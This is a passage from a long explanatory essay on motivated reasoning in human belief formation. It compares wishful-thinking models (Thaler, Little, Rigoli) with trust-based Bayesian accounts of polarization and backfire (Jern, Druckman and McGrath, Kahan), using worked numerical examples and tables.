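Wanting to believe something may affect people's reasoning only by determining which question they ask themselves. Kunda suggested that a man who wants to be outgoing asks himself "Am I outgoing?" and then looks for occasions when he was, which is the same positive test strategy that people use in Wason's task. When experimenters supplied the question, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behavior than people asked whether they were introverted. This would also explain why trying to be unbiased doesn't help much. In a 1984 follow-up to the death penalty study, telling readers to be unbiased had no effect on how they judged the research, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed the bias.

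Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate could make someone more biased if they also want a particular answer, because more thought produces more justifications for that answer. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

### Three ways to protect a belief

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Taber and Lodge looked for the steps by which people protect their political views. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action with 262 students. They asked the students to be even-handed because the students would have to explain the debate to others. In one task, students chose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read from a computer grid, which labeled each argument with the name of the group that had made it. In another, they rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Students in the second experiment also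 wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments.

The students tended to choose arguments from their own side and to rate them as stronger. They accepted these arguments without much thought and argued against opposing ones. Each habit changes a different part of the rule for updating an estimate. For example, the woman who thinks that 40,000 people came to a demonstration, give or take 10,000, might dislike the cause and prefer a small crowd.

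People who seek out information they expect to agree with change which evidence they see. Suppose a reader estimates a number at 40,000, with a margin of error of 10,000. Ten newspapers have each made a count about as uncertain as her estimate, and five report 40,000 while five report 60,000. If she reads all ten, she should revise her estimate to about 49,000. If she reads only the five she expects to agree with her, her estimate stays at 40,000 and her margin of error shrinks to about 4,000. She has given each report the right weight but hasn't allowed for how she chose them.

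People who discount information that conflicts with their beliefs expect a message to be less accurate the more it contradicts them. Past a certain point, a more contradictory message can therefore change their beliefs less. Suppose a reader's own estimate of some number is 40,000, give or take 10,000. She normally expects a newspaper to be off by 10,000, but adds to this the distance between its figure and hers. If it reports 50,000, she expects an error of 20,000 and moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 42,000. If it reports 60,000, she expects an error of 30,000 and moves a tenth of the way, again to 42,000. If it reports 120,000, she moves only to about 41,000.

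Arguing against new evidence can move a person's belief further away from it. Suppose a woman estimates that a crowd in a square numbered 40,000, and a newspaper then reports 60,000. She gives the report the same weight as her own estimate and moves to 50,000. She then recalls that the square is small and that it rained, and she treats this as another report, which puts the crowd at 20,000. If she gives all three figures equal weight, she is back at 40,000. A second argument of the same kind takes her to 35,000, so she now believes the crowd was smaller than she did before she read the newspaper. Her mistake is to count as new evidence things she already knew when she made her first estimate.

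Taber and Lodge found polarization, mainly among students who had strong views and knew a lot about politics. They measured attitudes before and after the tasks, which the 1979 death penalty study had not done. They suspected that other researchers who measured attitudes directly had missed the effect because the arguments they used were too dry to arouse partisan feeling. Those researchers had also often relied on a single question, which leaves people who start near the end of the scale little room to become more extreme. Still, all the students came from one university, and they already held their attitudes before the study. A student who strongly favors gun control probably both wants it to work and believes that it does, and either the desire or the belief could make her doubt an argument against it.

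Later research supports some of these habits better than others. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that the evidence is clearest that people judge information more harshly when it conflicts with their views. People also prefer to read things they agree with, but this preference varies a lot between studies, and they remember information that fits their views only slightly better. These last two findings are hard to interpret because a partisan may either avoid the other side's arguments or study them in order to rebut them, so neither choice is strong evidence of a motive.

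### Identity-protective cognition

The women who drank coffee had a personal reason to doubt the article, but in politics the reason may be a person's relationship to other people. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's standing in a group or protect a value. The Cultural Cognition Project uses the term "politically motivated reasoning" for the form that shapes mass political opinion, and traces it to the group affinities that define people's identities.

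Such reasoning may do an individual almost no harm. Suppose a woman lives in a town where nearly everyone opposes a certain gun law. The law would be worth $100 to each of 200 million people, including her, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether it passes. Her expected gain from being right is a thousandth of a cent. If being right would spoil even one dinner with her neighbors, she is better off being wrong. Her neighbors are in the same position, so together they can vote down a law that would have benefited all of them.

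The calculation assumes that she cares only about her own gain. If she also cares about everyone else's, the expected benefit of her vote is $2,000, so being wrong matters more to her. The calculation also assumes that her belief affects only her vote. A farmer choosing which trees to plant for the next thirty years can lose a lot of money by being wrong about the climate, whatever his neighbors think.

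### A wish as an extra piece of evidence

The economist Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, adds a person's wishes to Bayes' rule as an extra term. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding, the rule is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × [m(true) − m(false)]

Here m(true) and m(false) measure how motivated the person is to believe that the hypothesis is true or false, and φ measures how susceptible they are to motivated reasoning. If φ is zero, or if they have no preference between the two answers, the extra term disappears and they follow Bayes' rule. Otherwise they update as if their preference were another piece of evidence.

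Suppose a man's wish is strong enough to triple his odds, and that he starts at even odds. His final belief depends on the strength of the evidence against what he wants to believe:

| Evidence against the hypothesis | Probability without the wish | Probability with the wish |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 23% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 3% |

When the evidence against his view is weak, the wish reverses his conclusion, so he ends up more confident after hearing it. When the evidence is strong, the same wish raises the probability by only two points. This matches Kunda's claim that people can't believe whatever they like.

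Thaler applies the formula to one piece of news at a time. Over a series, it matters whether the wish counts once or every time. Ten independent reports, each 1.5 to 1 against the hypothesis, should leave the man at about 58 to 1 against it. If the wish triples his odds only once, he ends at 19 to 1 against. If it triples them with every report, each report becomes 2 to 1 in favor, and he ends at 1,024 to 1 in favor. But if each report were 10 to 1 against, he would become almost certain that the hypothesis was false, even if the wish counted every time. A wish that affects every report can therefore sustain a belief through any number of weak reports, but strong ones will quickly overturn it.

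### How one wish distorts other beliefs

Thaler's formula covers one hypothesis, but the trivia players also changed their minds about luck and about the average student. The political scientist Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, explains why. He separates core beliefs, where a person wants a particular answer, from auxiliary beliefs, where they don't. In his model, people settle on the combination of conclusions that maximizes

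log(probability of the combination, given the evidence) + value of believing it

Little's example is a newspaper report that a politician has abused her office for private gain. Suppose a reader likes the politician and has no feelings about the newspaper. He started out 80% sure that she was honest, and gave a 10% chance that the newspaper was biased against her. A fair newspaper would print such a story 90% of the time if she were corrupt and 5% of the time if she were honest, while a biased one would print it 90% of the time either way. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

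| | Newspaper is fair | Newspaper is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Politician is honest | 12.5% | 25% |
| Politician is corrupt | 56.25% | 6.25% |

A neutral reader would conclude that the politician is corrupt and the newspaper fair. Suppose that wanting her to be honest triples the weight of both combinations in which she is honest. An honest politician with a biased newspaper then gets a weight of 75, more than the 56.25 for a corrupt politician with a fair one. An honest politician with a fair newspaper gets only 37.5. The reader decides that the newspaper is biased only because that is the most plausible way for the politician to be honest.

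Some of his suspicion is reasonable. Even a neutral reader should raise the probability that the newspaper is biased from 10% to about 31%. But the reader who likes the politician may keep distrusting the newspaper on subjects where he has no preference. Someone who met him only then would see him reasoning correctly from a low opinion of the newspaper, and couldn't know that this opinion came from wishful thinking about the politician.

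Little also shows that people distort a belief more when they are less sure of it. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped, the distortion equals the strength of the wish multiplied by the variance of the belief, so doubling the margin of error quadruples the distortion. He applies the model to people from advantaged groups who think they face heavy discrimination. A man who wants to think well of his ability has a motive to believe he faces discrimination, because succeeding against obstacles takes more talent.

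### Why people would reason this way

In some economic models, people hold pleasant beliefs because they enjoy them. Thaler found that participants favored news that flattered their party or their own performance, but did not trust good news about strangers more than bad news. This suggests that people don't favor a belief just because it is pleasant.

The evidence that people favor good news is mixed. In a 1951 experiment that Kunda describes, children were more likely to predict that they would draw a picture card when a picture would earn them a point than when it would lose them one, even though they knew how many pictures were in the pack. But later reviews found that people were too hopeful in some studies, too gloomy in others and unbiased in still others. Researchers also disagree about whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Hutmacher and colleagues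 note that critics have blamed the apparent difference on the design of the experiments, and that researchers who think the difference is real have replied.

According to other theories, the reward is social. A person who sincerely believes a convenient claim is more persuasive than a liar, because she shows no signs of lying, and people blame her less if the claim turns out to be false. This would explain why the woman in the gun law example might change her mind instead of keeping quiet at dinner. A social reward also fits Thaler's results better than pleasure does, since people have more to gain socially from beliefs about their party and their own ability than from beliefs about strangers.

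These theories suggest why motivated reasoning might be useful, but not how a brain would do it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander proposes an answer that he calls speculative. Brains learn to repeat actions that turn out better than expected and to avoid those that turn out worse. This works well for choosing where to walk, but it would be disastrous for vision. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a person whose vision was trained this way would learn not to see lions, and would eventually be eaten by one. Alexander infers that the brain mostly shields perception from this kind of learning.

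He suggests that the shield is incomplete for newer tasks, such as doing taxes or thinking about politics. Opening a letter from the tax office is both an action and a way of finding something out. If it feels bad every time, a person may learn not to open the letters. Similarly, someone could learn not to check whether a policy he supported had worked, or to make excuses when it had not.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, several readers replied that the brain doesn't need to shield perception from reinforcement learning. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, but being eaten is much worse, so a brain that learned from total reward would still learn to see lions. They thought politics was different because the penalty for a mistake is remote, while friends get angry about an unwelcome opinion straight away.

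Alexander answered with an investor who checks the price of bitcoin every day but never sells. He feels poor when the arrow is red and rich when it is green, and he never suffers for misreading it. Yet he never starts seeing red arrows as green. This is good reason to think that something protects vision, though Alexander admitted that the brain might be unable to change the arrow without damaging eyesight in general. The example is not evidence that political beliefs lack the same protection. The readers' explanation is simpler, and it fits the argument that a mistaken political belief does the individual very little harm.

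### Belief as an unconscious bet

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if he exists. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that people unconsciously choose many of their beliefs by what they stand to gain from them. In his model, the mind first works out the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. It then calculates the expected value of accepting each one, and the person consciously believes the one with the highest value.

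For example, suppose Sally unconsciously estimates from the evidence that there is a 20% probability that the climate is changing. Believing in climate change is worth 10 to her if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the expected value of the belief is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If the expected value of believing it is a hoax is 2, she will believe in climate change, even though she unconsciously estimates that it is probably not real. If she then makes friends who ridicule people who worry about the climate, the value of believing in climate change falls, and she may come to believe it is a hoax without seeing any new evidence.

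This model considers the value of holding a belief, which can differ from the value of its being true. If a stable climate would benefit Sally equally whatever she believed, that benefit does not affect whether she believes the climate is stable. The model therefore predicts no general preference for good news, which is consistent with the mixed evidence. It also predicts that people will overestimate a danger when overlooking it would be harmful.

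Rigoli supports this prediction with an experiment in which participants estimated the chance that a child would pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond by putting up a fence than when he could do nothing. But a high estimate was also the way to get the fence built, so participants may have reported more danger than they believed there was.

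Rigoli concedes that the model is flexible enough to look partly like a "just so" story. Researchers can't directly observe what a belief is worth to someone, so they can explain almost any belief by choosing suitable values. He also thinks that theories that leave out motives cannot explain backfire. This is too strong, because a person who thinks a source is usually wrong should believe a claim less after the source reports it, regardless of what she would like to be true.

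### Three open questions

Hutmacher and colleagues identify three basic questions that decades of research have not settled. One is which goals trigger motivated reasoning. The leading candidate is protecting one's identity from a threat. This may explain even cases that seem unrelated to identity, since a heavy coffee drinker may see drinking coffee as part of who he is. But people show similar biases in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with their identity.

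It is unclear whether people judge conclusions they dislike by different standards or apply their usual standards more thoroughly. Studies also disagree about whether people who reason well are less biased or just better at finding justifications.

The hardest question about motivated reasoning is whether a biased judgment comes from a motive at all. Suppose one woman starts at 3 to 1 in favor of a claim and doesn't care whether it is true. Another starts at even odds but wants the claim to be true, which triples her odds in its favor. Both hear evidence that is 3 to 1 against the claim, and both end up at even odds. The two explanations predict the same data, a problem called observational equivalence. It is especially common in politics, because partisans usually want their existing beliefs to be true.

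## The rival account, in which people differ in whom they trust

Two people may react differently to the same report because they want different answers, or because they both want the right answer but disagree about who is likely to have it. The second explanation is called the credibility account. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that it fits most of the evidence on climate beliefs as well as motivated reasoning does.

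A climate skeptic reads a scientific report on human-caused warming and an article calling climate change a hoax. He dismisses the report and accepts the article. He may be protecting his skepticism, but a man with no stake in the answer, who was trying to get it right, would make the same serious mistake if he had little faith in scientists and trusted the newspaper that ran the article.

The difference matters when trying to change the skeptic's mind. If he distrusts the messenger, he needs to hear the evidence from someone he trusts, who may be a pastor rather than a scientist. But if he is protecting a conclusion, he will find fault with anyone who contradicts it.

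The habits that Taber and Lodge found can also have innocent causes. A woman who reads only newspapers that share her politics may be choosing the ones she thinks are most accurate, since people tend to trust sources that agree with them. A man who rates an opposing argument as weak may have a low opinion of whoever made it.

Trust is a weaker explanation for why people check unwelcome evidence more closely, but they can still do so for the sake of accuracy. In *Belief patterns with information processing*, Vaccari (2024) imagines two people who must bet on whether A or B is true. The first starts 70% sure of A and the second 70% sure of B. Part of the evidence can be seen at a glance and is right 60% of the time. The rest takes effort to read and is right 80% of the time. The first part favors A, which raises the probability of A to 78% for the first person and 39% for the second. Reading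 the rest would improve the first person's chance of winning by only 2 points, but the second person's by 19. So only the second person reads it, finds that it favors B, and lowers the probability of A to 14%. Both people are now more confident in their original view.

### One message, two explanations

The rule for updating an estimate shows how distrust and wishful thinking can lead to the same conclusion. A reader thinks humans have caused 20% of recent warming, with a variance of 100 (give or take 10 points). A scientist then tells her the figure is 100%. If she thinks the scientist's figure is about as uncertain as her own, she moves halfway, to 60%. If she gives it a variance of 1,900 (give or take 44 points), she moves only a twentieth of the way, to 24%.

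Another reader has nothing against scientists but wants to keep her current belief. The further a message is from her estimate, the less accurate she thinks it is, so she sets its variance at 23.75 times the distance. Here the distance is 80 points, so the variance is 1,900 and she also ends at 24%. The multiplier was chosen to make the two readers' answers match, but for any answer a distrustful reader gives, some multiplier would produce the same answer.

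A milder message from the same scientist separates them. If both start again from 20% and the scientist says 30%, the results are:

| Reader | Estimate after hearing 100% | Estimate after hearing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the scientist | 60% | 25% |
| Distrusts the scientist | 24% | 20.5% |
| Wants to keep her belief | 24% | about 23% |

The distrustful reader trusts the scientist no more than before, so she again moves a twentieth of the way, which is now half a point. The motivated reader finds the milder figure much easier to accept. It moves her about three-quarters as far as the first figure did, although it is only an eighth as far from her belief. In a real experiment, the two messages would have to go to different groups, because the first message could still influence how people responded to the second.

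### When a surprising claim counts against its source

This test works only if the distrustful reader made up her mind about the scientist beforehand. People also judge a source by what it tells them, and even someone who only wants the truth has good reason to.

Suppose a reader starts at the same 20% but has no firm opinion of the scientist. She thinks he is equally likely to be careful, in which case his figure has a variance of 100, or to be making numbers up, in which case he could say anything from 0 to 100. If he says 30%, which a careful scientist is more likely to say, her probability that he is careful rises to 69% and her estimate moves to 23.4%. If he says 60%, that probability falls to 5% and her estimate reaches only 21%. If he says 100%, she is practically certain that he made it up, and her estimate stays at 20%.

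She responds more to the mild message than to the extreme one, as the motivated reader did, even though she has no preference about the answer. According to Druckman and McGrath, someone with an accuracy goal rates a report without regard to what she already believes on the question. That standard is too strict, because this reader was right to let her belief about warming affect her rating of the scientist.

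The same inference works for claims that are either true or false. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of hearing someone say that the Earth is flat. The listener should then think a flat Earth slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable.

In a simple version, a reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one asserts the claim half of the time whether or not it is true. If a listener gives the claim a probability p and the source a probability r of being reliable, then after the source asserts the claim

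new odds of the claim = old odds × (1 + r) / (1 − r)

new trust in the source = 2rp / (1 + r(2p − 1))

Trust rises if the listener already thought the claim more likely than not, and falls if she thought it less likely than not. For listeners who all start with 60% trust, the figures are:

| Probability of the claim before | Probability after | Trust in the source after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3% |
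| 10% | 31% | 23% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% |

Gershman's man with the doubtful instrument reasoned in much the same way. But a human source goes on to make other claims, and a listener who has come to trust the source less will also be less persuaded by those. Suppose the source next makes a claim on an unrelated subject, which every listener thinks is as likely true as false. A listener who had given the first claim a 10% chance of being true now gives the second 62%, while one who had given the first 90% now gives the second 86%. They disagree about the second claim only because they disagreed about the first.

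This is reasonable for each of them, but if the first claim was true, the doubter has lowered her trust in someone who was right, and will learn less from him in future. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) argues that a learner who keeps updating on testimony and its source together can end up trusting only sources that support his existing evidence.

People do seem to learn about sources from their messages. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) examined how Americans responded to hearing how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Changes in how credible people found the scientists, especially in how skilled they thought the scientists were, accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief. The message made the scientists more credible, so revising beliefs about a claim and its source together doesn't always make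 trust collapse.

### How shared evidence can drive people apart

The physicist E. T. Jaynes questioned whether sharing information must bring people together, in a textbook passage that Stults (2009), in *Converging and diverging views*, reproduces. Jaynes's example, which *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* quotes, is a Mr. N who goes on television to say that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers all think he would certainly say this if the drug were unsafe. They disagree about how likely he would be to say it of a safe drug:

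| Viewer | Probability that the drug is safe, before | Chance that Mr. N would attack a safe drug | Probability that the drug is safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Mr. B | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Mr. C | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Mr. A and Mr. C agreed before the broadcast but now disagree sharply, while Mr. A and Mr. B held opposite views and now nearly agree. An observer who saw only that Mr. C ignored the warning might conclude that he wanted the drug to be safe.

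Political scientists have applied the same reasoning to voters. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, built a model that covers both Bayesian and biased learners. A decade later, Bullock argued in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* that Bayesians need not agree more as they learn, and that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. He thought partisans' reactions to news are surprisingly close to what Bayes' rule would produce, though he did not think most partisans are Bayesians.

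A gap can widen even between people who trust the source equally. Suppose one person's estimate is 20 with a variance of 25, and another's is 30 with a variance of 100. If both hear 100 from a source with a variance of 100, they move to 36 and 65. The gap grows from 10 points to 29 because the first person was surer at the start. Doubt about what signals mean can also keep people disagreeing forever, as it did with Ruth and Omar over the inspections. But widening gaps are less puzzling than polarization, where one person moves up and the other down.

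Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when polarization is possible for two people who reason correctly, agree about how the relevant facts are connected, and differ only in their starting probabilities. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, they share a likelihood ratio, so their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects the evidence. For example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

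Their account of the 1979 death penalty study adds what experts think as a factor. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but gives only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it does not deter murder, and gives an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that when the experts are right, 90% of studies reach the correct result, and that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes studies no better than a coin toss.

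Alice and Bob now read one study on each side. Conflicting results are much more likely if the experts are wrong, so both trust the experts less. Alice thinks the experts probably deny that the death penalty deters, so her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. Bob thinks the experts probably believe that it deters, so his confidence in deterrence falls from 20% to 12%.

Jern and colleagues do not claim that the students of 1979 reasoned this way, since nobody asked the students what they thought experts believed. The model also gets a detail wrong, because it predicts that a study against deterrence will lower a supporter's confidence somewhat even if it is read second, but supporters who read that study second reported a slight increase. And direct measurements of attitudes have mostly failed to find the polarization that the model is meant to explain. The model does show that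 such polarization, if it occurred, would not prove bias.

Alice and Bob's assumptions are not especially rare, either. When Jern and colleagues chose probabilities at random for three suitable arrangements of causes, the beliefs of between 5% and 12% of the simulated pairs moved apart in opposite directions. Other work, such as *Rational Irrationality*, has fitted models of this type to beliefs about climate change.

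Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a medical puzzle to find out whether people reason like this when they have no stake in the answer. A patient has one of four diseases, two in each of two classes. A doctor might give the first class a 65% chance, made up of 40% for one disease and 25% for the other. The diseases in the second class have chances of 30% and 5%. One test then points to the 40% disease and another to the 5% disease. They can't both be right, and the second is far more likely to be wrong. If tests are right 70% of the time, the doctor should become 82% sure of the first class. A doctor who sees the same results but started with the opposite figures should become 82% sure of the second class.

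Among people who saw results like these and had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain of their first diagnosis, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests named only the class of disease. Many people still answered wrongly. When people were not asked about accuracy, the most common response was to become less certain.

In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people and got similar proportions, 45% against 31%. But on average, people who should have become more certain were no more certain than the control group. In the best-fitting model, people can consider only two possibilities at a time, which makes them polarize less than they should.

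Gelpí and colleagues then gave 1,206 people similar puzzles about problems in their home state. For half of them, one of the possible causes would mean a 5% increase in their own taxes. This had no significant effect on how people changed their minds, and models that included a motive fitted worse than the best model without one. An imaginary tax increase is a weak motive compared with a person's politics, so the result is weak evidence about partisans. But it does show that people's beliefs can diverge for reasons unrelated to what they want.

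### Backfire without a directional goal

A belief can also move away from a message because the listener distrusts the speaker. Druckman and McGrath borrow an explanation from the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, who considered listeners outside a speaker's intended audience. If such a listener thinks the speaker is well informed but has opposing goals, the listener should do the opposite of what the speaker advises.

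For instance, a farmer hears a politician from the other party urge her supporters to back a bill. At first he thinks the bill is as likely to help farmers as to hurt them. Because her supporters' interests usually conflict with his, he thinks she would recommend 80% of the bills that hurt farmers and 40% of those that help them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 2, and his probability that the bill would help him falls from 50% to 33%. Her message makes him more doubtful about the bill, even though he is only trying to find out what is good for him.

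The politician's praise lowers the farmer's confidence in a bill only if he thinks she is more likely to praise a bill when it is bad for him. If he had only the ordinary distrust of thinking she would praise every bill, he would learn nothing from her praise and stay at 50%. The stronger distrust is often plausible with policies, but with facts the source has to be stranger. A fourth viewer might think that a rival drug company pays Mr. N, and that the company attacks mainly safe drugs because those are the ones taking its customers. If the viewer puts the chance of an attack at 50% for a safe drug and 20% for an unsafe one, the broadcast raises his confidence that the drug is safe from 90% to 96%.

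*Scientific Polarization* (2017) builds backfire into a model of scientists who share results. Jill hears evidence E from her colleague Ian and isn't sure that it is real. Her new probability for a hypothesis H is an average of what she would believe if it were real and what she would believe if it were not:

new P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E is real) + P(H|not E) × P(E is not real)

Suppose Jill is 50% confident in a claim, and would move to 70% if she were certain that Ian's evidence was real and to 30% if she were certain it was not. If she is 90% sure that it is real, she ends at 66%. If she is only 20% sure, she ends at 38%, below where she started. In the model, Jill trusts Ian less the further his beliefs are from hers, so if they disagree enough, she moves away from the view his evidence supports. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) calls this "anti-updating" and connects it with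 the backfire effect.

Before Ian spoke, Jill thought there was a 50% chance of getting such evidence. To lower that to 20% after his report, she must think that his reporting the evidence makes it less likely to have occurred. That might be fair if Ian were a saboteur, but it is harsh for a colleague who merely disagrees with her. The modelers also tried a version in which Jill ignores Ian once her trust in his evidence drops to the probability she gave it beforehand. That seems closer to how a sensible scientist would treat someone she thought careless.

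If these explanations are right, backfire should be more common on questions of policy than on questions of fact. Druckman and McGrath note that nearly all the evidence of backfire on climate change comes from questions about policy. But people answering such questions may exaggerate their opposition to send a message, without having changed their minds.

### Whether the account explains too much

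Whatever a reader's new estimate is, some level of trust will explain it. In the warming example, a reader who moves from 20% to 59% must have given the scientist's figure a variance of about 105, and one who moves to 21% must have given it 7,900. If she moves down to 15%, a defender can say that she thinks the scientist works for her opponents. Rigoli's model had the same problem with the value of holding a belief. To make a prediction that could fail, a researcher would have to measure the reader's trust before she hears the message, preferably on another subject, and calculate her new estimate from that measurement.

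Even measuring people's trust in a source may not rule out a motive, because the motive may have caused the distrust. Little's reader, who came to distrust a newspaper because he liked the politician it accused, would sincerely report low trust in a later survey. The credibility account would then seem to explain his next reaction completely. In his case, the two accounts describe different stages of one process.

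Distrust can also increase the influence of wishes on beliefs. Jaynes himself thought that virtually all news reporting was designed to indoctrinate. Gelman (2017), in *Ed Jaynes outta control*, replied that a person who takes this view can't trust anything he reads, and so goes through life believing whatever sounds good to him. This fits Thaler's formula, in which a wish matters most when the evidence is weak, because someone who distrusts every source has only weak evidence.

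In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst objects to standard Bayesian explanations of polarization, including those based on trust. He points out that a Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. A student who expects four years at a particular college to leave her 70% sure of something, on average, should already be 70% sure. Yet people can often foresee which way their choices will move their opinions. Dorst thinks polarization can still be rational, but only under looser rules than the standard ones. His objection doesn't apply to changes that people don't foresee. For example, a pollster may know that a channel's viewers will become more skeptical even though the viewers don't expect it.

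Defenders of the credibility account can answer some of this criticism. Jern and colleagues respond to the charge that Bayesian models are too flexible by pointing out that the models rule out some behavior. A gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favors red after every spin, whether it lands on red, black or green, is irrational whatever he assumes about the wheel. A person who lost confidence in a scientist whatever the scientist said would be making the same mistake.

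Druckman and McGrath reply that they called motivated reasoning hard to identify, not rare. They say researchers who report it have to show that a directional goal affected how people judged the evidence. A researcher who finds a source credible may assume that anyone who rejects it has a motive, when the person may simply disagree that the source is credible. People can also come to distrust scientists without wanting to, if the politicians and commentators they listen to keep describing scientists as paid advocates. Bayes and Druckman (2021), in *Motivated reasoning and climate change*, likewise call for closer attention to what motivates people.

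This reply is a fair criticism of past studies, but it supports the credibility account no more than its rival. A better test would compare two equally surprising claims from the same source, one welcome and one unwelcome. Someone who judges sources only by how plausible their claims are should lose the same amount of trust in the source after either claim, while someone with a directional goal should lose less after the welcome one.

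## Experiments that try to separate motive from trust

To show that a wish changed someone's belief, a researcher has to rule out everything else that could have changed it. This requires manipulating or measuring what people want to be true, knowing what they already believe and have heard, and giving them evidence whose credibility doesn't depend on their politics, and few experiments do all three.

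Showing people evidence and watching their beliefs is not enough. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines six people who read a study of global warming. All six agree that its results are three times as probable if humans are the main cause as if they are not. But Ron and Rose had read the study before the experiment, so it tells them nothing new. Their probabilities that humans are the main cause are:

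| | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donny | Democrat | 67% | 86% |
| Dave | Democrat | 91% | 97% |
| Daphne | Democrat | 33% | 60% |
| Rita | Republican | 1% | 3% |
| Ron | Republican | 9% | 9% |
| Rose | Republican | 67% | 67% |

The gap between the party averages grows from 38 points to 55, although nobody has misjudged the study.

### Two common designs

Researchers often try to avoid this problem by comparing how people rate evidence of the same quality. Some describe the same methods to everyone but vary whether the conclusion is welcome, as the 1979 death penalty study did. Others present the same information but vary which party is said to support it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call these designs outcome switching and party cues. They argue that both often fail because switching the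 conclusion or the party changes other things that affect reasoning besides the motive.

Changing a study's conclusion also changes how plausible the study is. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that a gun law reduces crime. She thinks half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. If a study finds that the law works, she should think the study is 60% likely to be sound. If a study with identical methods finds the opposite, she should think that study is only 34% likely to be sound. She would give these ratings even if she didn't care whether the law worked.

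A new endorsement changes what people know about a policy. Suppose a voter has found that she likes 80% of the bills her party supports and 30% of those the other party supports. If she reads a two-sentence summary of a tax bill and then learns which party supports it, she can infer a lot about what the summary left out.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried to separate motive from trust by asking people how much a fact would change their minds. They asked 2,000 Americans about issues including climate change, where the fact was that 19 of the past 20 years were the hottest on record. Some learned that the fact was true and then gave their opinion. Others said what they would think if it were true, and a control group gave their opinion without hearing it. People who only imagined the fact said it would change their views. But the views of people who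 learned it was true were indistinguishable from the control group's, mainly when the fact went against their ideology.

Lilley and Wheaton take this as strong evidence of motivated reasoning, but distrust could explain much of the result. People answering a hypothetical question are asked to assume the fact is true, while people who are told it is true can still doubt it, and will doubt it more if it is surprising.

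Another of their results is harder to explain by distrust. People who had predicted their reaction later learned the real fact, and mostly kept to their prediction on the question it covered, but not on a closely related one. If they simply doubted the fact, they should have discounted it on both questions. But they may have just wanted to look consistent.

### Kahan's test

Kahan accepts that a widening gap proves little, but thinks a good experiment can still detect a motive. The researcher should show everyone the same evidence, change only what it means for their group, and see whether that changes how much weight they give it. The test doesn't require their beliefs to change, since someone with a strong prior belief may barely move after weighing the evidence fairly.

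In one experiment, people watched a film of a protest. Some thought the protesters were against abortion, and others thought they were campaigning for gay rights. People with opposite values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at pedestrians, and people with the same values gave opposite accounts depending on which protest they thought they were watching.

Viewers all saw the same film, but Tappin and colleagues' objection still applies. A viewer who believes that anti-abortion protesters often harass people has a reason to interpret an unclear scuffle as harassment. This would be the same kind of inference as blaming a surprising reading on an unreliable instrument.

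Kahan has a better case in an experiment on geoengineering (cooling the planet with technology). People who favored free markets rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, which might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People suspicious of markets found the same evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter limits. The readings differed in the policy that seemed to follow from the evidence, and a policy's appeal has no bearing on whether the planet is warming.

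Even this result may partly reflect trust. Supporters of free markets may see climate scientists as hostile to business after reading a call for stricter limits, but not after reading about a technological solution. To rule this out, the researchers would have to measure trust in the scientists after each article.

### Skin cream and gun control

Trust matters less if participants only have to say what a table of numbers shows. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 Americans such a task. Some of them saw these results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

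| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

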